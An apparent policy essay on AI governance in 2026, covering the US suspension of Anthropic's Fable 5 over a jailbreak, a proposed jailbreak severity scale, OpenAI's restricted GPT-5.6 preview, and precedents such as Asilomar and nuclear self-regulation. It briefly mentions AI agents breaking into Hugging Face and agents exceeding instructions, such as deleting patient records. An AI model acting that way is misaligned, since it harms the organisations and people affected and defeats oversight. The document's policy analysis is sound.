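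American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, and it is why the ban could apply to foreigners in California. The ban could also affect foreigners who used the model through another product. If a Canadian engineer in Texas used a coding tool that sent her requests to Fable 5, her employer might have had to block the tool, even if neither of them knew which model it used.

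Export controls fit a hosted model awkwardly. Foreign users never receive the weights, so a company could argue that it has exported nothing. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so that argument remains untested. Export controls also address who may use a model, while the complaint about Fable 5 was that its safeguards had a gap. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the directive would not have applied to him if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from other users.

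### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was that there was no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale would rate each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column below gives a rough, unofficial rating of Amazon's finding, based on Anthropic's description.

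| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing public tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts | Low, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try | Unclear |
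| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online | Possibly high, if users need only ask the model to find and fix flaws |

The criteria can conflict, as they do here, and the June proposal did not explain how to combine them. A jailbreak that is easy to find and use is still harmless if it unlocks nothing dangerous, so a simple average would be a poor choice, and capability gain should probably come first.

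For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to attack power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also planned to monitor reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

The scale would help officials and companies discuss the same facts, but companies drafted it, and low ratings protect their sales. The first criterion will also lower a jailbreak's score as public models improve, even though the jailbreak remains just as useful to an attacker. The proposal did not require the government to leave a model alone if its jailbreak scored low.

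### The GPT-5.6 preview

The US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 before the model launched. On Wednesday 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because of the request, The Information reported. The request came from the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

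The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers, and officials responded. Altman wrote in a memo quoted by The Decoder that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

OpenAI's own rules did not require this delay. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but could not produce a working one, so OpenAI judged it below the Critical threshold in its safety framework. In effect, the government replaced OpenAI's standard for a general release with a stricter, unpublished one.

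CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source saying the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

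### What changed in the autumn

GPT-6 Astra was the kind of model the new framework was meant for, because OpenAI itself had rated its hacking ability Critical. OpenAI released it on 3 September, a month after the White House finished the framework. But the framework was secret and CAISI had stopped publishing its results on American models, so outsiders had no government source for checking how long any official review had lasted or what it had found. A company can describe the review in its system card, but readers then have to rely on the company's account of how the government judged its product.

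On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. Its main provisions are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies. The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn its provisions into law. December's pledge to hire auditors set a deadline for one provision, but as of early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the rest.

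CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows Trump's instruction that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the agency's duties, which include both testing American models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An agency with both jobs may hesitate to publish a finding that foreign regulators could use.

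On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI still had no permanent leader. Some critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

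A test result is more likely to affect a release if the officials who negotiate with the company see it immediately, but those officials also have political reasons to want a particular result. Publishing at least a summary of each evaluation would make interference easier to notice.

### Can a developer refuse?

Legally, a developer can decline to join the review and release its model anyway. But any developer considering this after June 2026 knows that the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market within three days of its launch. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. OpenAI therefore had reason to wait even if the White House is right that no law required approval.

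Suppose Heron's developer loses $10 million for each day the model is off the market. A 13-day preview like OpenAI's would cost it $130 million, and a 19-day suspension like Anthropic's would cost $190 million. On those figures alone, it should agree to the preview only if it thinks refusing has more than a 68% chance of leading to a suspension. But nobody knew in advance that Anthropic's suspension would last 19 days, and the threat of suspension is powerful mainly because it has no fixed limit. If the developer fears a 100-day suspension, which would cost $1 billion, a 13% chance is enough to make it agree.

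Companies also have reasons to cooperate. RUSI points out that giving officials early access can help a developer win government contracts, and that a company negotiating alone has little power to resist. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labeled a supply chain risk, was in a particularly weak position.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, describes an informal licensing system without consistent rules. They are right about how it works in practice. A formal licensing system would at least have to tell companies what standard to meet, and would usually let them appeal.

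The government has a serious security case. Officials worry that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse these models, and CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. The government may have secret information about hostile states' plans. A developer under pressure to launch may also overrate its own safeguards, and a two-week delay is small compared with the damage a successful attack on a hospital network could do.

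This is a much better argument for testing a model before release than for suspending it afterwards on undisclosed evidence. The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out that defenders need the models. When the directive took Mythos 5 offline, American companies using it to repair their software lost access too, and even the first to regain it waited two weeks. If reporting a jailbreak can lead to a ban, people who find one have a reason not to report it, unless they work for a competitor and would welcome the ban.

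The companies accept some government control. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. It thinks suspending every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. OpenAI called its preview a short-term step and asked for a repeatable process. It opposes making such government approval the long-term default because, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, it thinks this keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders.

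These positions suit companies that could handle the paperwork, but a published process would help smaller developers as well. It could keep the benchmark classified while setting a maximum review length, requiring written reasons for a restriction and letting developers appeal.

### Allies who can lose access overnight

Foreign governments and companies had no part in the decision to suspend Fable 5, although it cut off their access too. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and used it to argue for AI that Europe controls. The limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June covered only American organisations. A British bank that had started using the model to look for flaws would have had to stop, without knowing for how long.

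The new framework gives allies further reasons to worry. The US government can see a covered model before any foreign partner, and it helps choose which partners get access next. Allied officials don't know the threshold for coverage or the rules for choosing partners. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which also lets the AI Office demand access to a model, but under published law.

Some countries are looking for alternatives to American models. The European Commission has proposed building up Europe's own computing infrastructure and AI tools, and a group of companies including BAE Systems plans a British frontier model. Neither will replace American models soon. A quicker option is an open-weight model, which no government can switch off once a user has a copy. Many of the best are Chinese, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

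American officials restricted Fable 5 partly to keep its abilities away from China. If allies respond to the restriction by building on Chinese models instead, the United States will have less influence over the AI they use, and CAISSI will be able to test those models only after their developers have published them.

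## How will today's norms shape the rules for more advanced AI?

Other industries also set their own safety rules before governments regulated them. Four of these efforts ended very differently, and the reasons help in judging which AI practices will last.

### The Asilomar guidelines

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher on a summer course warned that the bacteria might spread cancer genes, and Mertz gave up the experiment. In 1974 her supervisor, Paul Berg, and other leading biologists asked scientists to postpone two types of *recombinant DNA* experiment, in which researchers join genes from different organisms. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how the work could go ahead safely.

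*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the Asilomar organisers narrowed the discussion. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and control over research, but decided against it. At the opening session, one organiser asked participants to leave out military uses and the genetic engineering of humans.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, or bacteria that were unlikely to spread to people. The guidelines applied to scientists with NIH grants but not to private companies, and checks on the scientists seem to have been weak. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. His team kept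 working with the clones after discovering the breach, and the university investigated only when rumours spread.

Congress never regulated the technique. *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early. But the evidence about the risks also became more reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its rules. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the December 1978 revision suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

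Towns and cities filled part of the gap. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents, whose recommendations went beyond the NIH guidelines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, counts ninety communities around Boston with their own rules by 2024. Biotechnology companies came to prefer places with such rules, because a town that had already settled the question was less likely to turn against a new factory.

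### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialised companies. Some of these companies belong to a consortium whose members voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences, such as parts of a deadly virus. In 2024 the United States made screening by suppliers a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order paused the requirement in May 2025, according to the newsletter The Counterfactual.

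A stricter version followed on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days.

The policy requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), and Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. It also leaves out machines already in use and researchers without federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover everyone. The bipartisan *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate,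 2026) would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading American biotechnology firms already apply its standards.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that the synthesis industry supports mandatory screening. This makes commercial sense, because companies that screen bear costs that careless rivals avoid. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* describes a June 2026 appeal for mandatory screening, backed by people ranging from the chief executives of the major AI labs to AI sceptics. Such a law is easier for AI companies to support because it would mostly bind the synthesis industry.

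Near-universal screening can still fail. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and want to make it hard for attackers to tell which ones don't. If one supplier in five doesn't screen, an attacker who picks at random has a 20% chance of finding one, while an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can go straight to one.

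### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That year the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. All 26 utilities belonged to it by 2015, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of the institute. INPO grades each plant confidentially, and its inspectors include staff from other utilities.

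A bad grade matters because of pressure from the industry's insurer and the government regulator. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that the industry's mutual insurer, owned by its customers, sells only to INPO members and uses the inspections to help set premiums. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can revoke a plant's licence. In one case INPO gave the commission damaging information about a plant owner, and the owner's two top executives lost their jobs.

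The utilities cooperated because they realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard history, takes its title from this realisation. Since 1975 the law had required all operators to help pay after a major accident at any plant, but this shared liability had not been enough to make them police each other before they had lived through one.

After a two-year investigation, POGO accused the commission in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* of letting the industry leave significant safety problems unfixed for nearly twenty years. A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to come out, other plant owners pressed for a settlement.

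### Nanomaterials that companies did not report

In September 2006 the British government asked companies to report which *nanomaterials* they made or used. Nanomaterials have extremely small structures and can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. The government received 11 submissions in two years, two of them from universities.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried harder, approaching more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations before and during its own scheme, which opened in January 2008. According to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials by December, but about 90% of the nanomaterials probably on sale had not been reported. Only four companies agreed to help produce new safety data. EDF's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine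 Safety* adds that the submissions contained little safety data and that companies kept much of the information confidential.

Companies could stay out without penalty, and taking part could be risky, because the EPA used the submissions to find several companies that should have filed legal notices about their products. The EPA still called the scheme a success because it had learned a good deal about the industry, but it began to consider using its mandatory powers. Canada was already preparing a compulsory survey. EDF's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009) says that other governments had watched the voluntary schemes fail and drawn the same conclusion.

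### Which of these conditions does AI share?

| What helped in other industries | Where it helped | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could withhold money or insurance | Recombinant DNA, nuclear power | Large customers can, but developers have no common funder or insurer |
| A regulator could shut down a member that refused to improve | Nuclear power | Partly in the EU; no general licensing law in the US |
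| Members competed little and used similar technology | Nuclear power | No |
| Nearly everyone who mattered took part | Nuclear power | No |
| Research made the danger look smaller | Recombinant DNA | No; tests and accidents have raised concern about hacking |

Ellis doubts that other industries can copy INPO. Utilities mostly served separate regions and kept few secrets from each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. The Forum would also need credible inspectors. *Beyond Training* argues that some forms of verification mean little unless an independent body certifies them, though an industry consortium could set up that body. The developers' December promise to hire outside auditors is a small step toward independent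 inspection.

Trout would speed this up by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own. The mutual could inspect every developer, and the legal mandate would protect them from claims that cooperating on safety violates competition law. The main difficulty is that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A disaster ten times as large would cost the insurer no more than that, so its premiums would understate the worst risks.

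Frontier AI looks most like the DNA synthesis industry, where an attacker needs only one careless supplier and can split a forbidden order among several. But AI is in a worse position, because attackers know which models they can download and strip of their safeguards.

### Does early practice persist?

Maas expects existing practice to limit later rules, and there are good reasons to agree. Legislators can copy existing text, as New York did with California's. A rule that uses existing testers and agencies costs less to set up than one that needs new ones. Customers also plan around existing arrangements. Around Boston, investors came to rely on local DNA rules as protection against sudden public opposition.

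Gaps in rules also persist. In 1976 critics told the NIH that its guidelines would not bind privately funded work. Fifty years later, the new policy on DNA screening has the same gap. Federal agencies keep using this approach because they can attach conditions to their own grants without waiting for Congress.

A crisis or a new government can still overturn a practice quickly. The Three Mile Island accident led to a new institution within the year. Maas's review also cites the protests that led to a de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in Europe in the late 1990s. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stated that no institution could force a frontier developer to delay or withdraw a model. Two months later, the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5.

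Crises seem to change who decides, and whether a rule is binding, more easily than they change what companies do. These examples are easier to reconcile with that distinction in mind. American policy on DNA screening changed direction twice in two and a half years, but the checks on customers and sequences stayed much the same. The dispute over Fable 5 ended with a better classifier and more government testing, but classifiers and government testing both existed before the dispute.

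That pattern may not hold after a much worse accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of operators that had done nothing wrong. Similarly, a government that bans a type of AI system after a catastrophe will not need to draw on any developer's testing methods.

### Where the norms fit advanced AI badly

Most current norms take effect when a developer releases a model, and the existing rules on internal use are much less extensive. Suppose a developer keeps a model inside the company for a year and uses it to design a successor. A flaw in the first model could spread to the successor before most of these norms applied. A company ahead of its competitors also has a commercial reason to keep its best research tool to itself.

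The recombinant DNA guidelines are a better precedent. They base precautions on the danger of the experiment, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. An equivalent rule for AI would base the strength of sandboxing and monitoring on the model's capabilities and tools, starting in training. The controls that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face partly do this.

Usage policies and trusted access are also designed as if the danger comes from the customer. Checking a hospital's identity helps keep criminals out, but it doesn't show whether an agent will delete patient records while trying to free up disk space. Threatening to close an account can deter a dishonest customer but not a model, so the developer has to limit what the model can do.

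A small failure rate matters more when agents run for days. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of seriously exceeding its instructions in any hour, and the hours are independent, the chance that it does so during a three-day run is about 7%. A company that starts 1,000 such runs should expect this to happen in about 70 of them. Reviewing the records afterward may be too late to prevent the damage.

Toh and Jain would therefore rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only answers prompts. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. A rating of 3 or 4 would move a system towards the tier with the strictest access rules, even if its test scores alone would not.

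The idea is sensible but hard to apply at release, because autonomy depends partly on what the customer builds. The same model could be at level 1 in a writing program that asks before each step and at level 3 in a program that manages a company's servers. A rule about autonomy would have to bind the businesses that build agents as well as the model's developer.

The norms and the laws based on them cover a small group of companies, and the laws often identify models by the computing power used to train them. If better methods halve the computing power needed each year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 calculations to train today will take 10^26 in two years, and after that it will fall below California's threshold while remaining just as dangerous. Many more companies will be able to afford to train it by then, including some that have never published a safety framework. Toh and Jain would keep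 computing power only as a first filter and rely mainly on tests for dangerous abilities. These tests are more accurate, but they can't be run until the model exists.

### Build on the norms, license developers or keep rules voluntary?

Schuett and colleagues want regulation to build on current practice, starting with broad principles and adding specific rules later. They state the assumptions behind this approach, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives even so differ from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that stricter rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

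The events of 2026 mostly support the assumptions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic anticipated its own break-ins, so a detailed rulebook written a year earlier would probably have missed them too. But the approach also needs regulators who can look closely at what companies do, because a principle is voluntary in practice if nobody checks whether companies follow it. Schuett and colleagues call building that capacity urgent, and the American testing centre is still small.

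*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for licensing. It suggests that governments may soon need to approve the largest training runs in advance, inspect data centres and require independent tests throughout training. A company that refused could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The main advantage of licensing over rules about release is that it would cover models that never leave the company. It would also replace informal pressure on developers with a known procedure.

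It, too, relies on computing power to decide which models to cover, so more models would escape if training took less of it. A regulator would also need to know which training runs are safe, and developers often don't know that. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear power and aviation rules to AI. But nuclear and aviation regulators oversee technology that changes more slowly than AI.

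Licensing can coexist with industry norms. The US government enforces minimum standards for nuclear plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, pushes its members to exceed them. An AI regulator could likewise license developers on a few basic conditions, such as secure model weights and monitored testing, and let an industry body develop the other standards.

The White House prefers to keep the rules voluntary, as in its June executive order. *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, from the House Science Committee, takes the same approach to DNA and is meant to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" through voluntary standards. Supporters can argue that guidelines are quicker to revise than laws, as the NIH showed when it relaxed its own. They can also argue that a licence protects large companies from new competitors, which is a real danger if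 the largest companies help to write its conditions.

The nanomaterials schemes are the best evidence against relying on voluntary participation, because the companies that stayed out were the ones regulators knew least about. The same is likely in AI, where the developers that sign pledges and answer surveys already have safety staff, and a voluntary system cannot require the others to take part.

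As a compromise modeled on the government's DNA policy, agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet published safety standards. This would need no new law and would reach most of the leading American companies. But a later administration could drop the condition as easily as this one paused the earlier DNA rules. The government can also use its purchasing power against safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.
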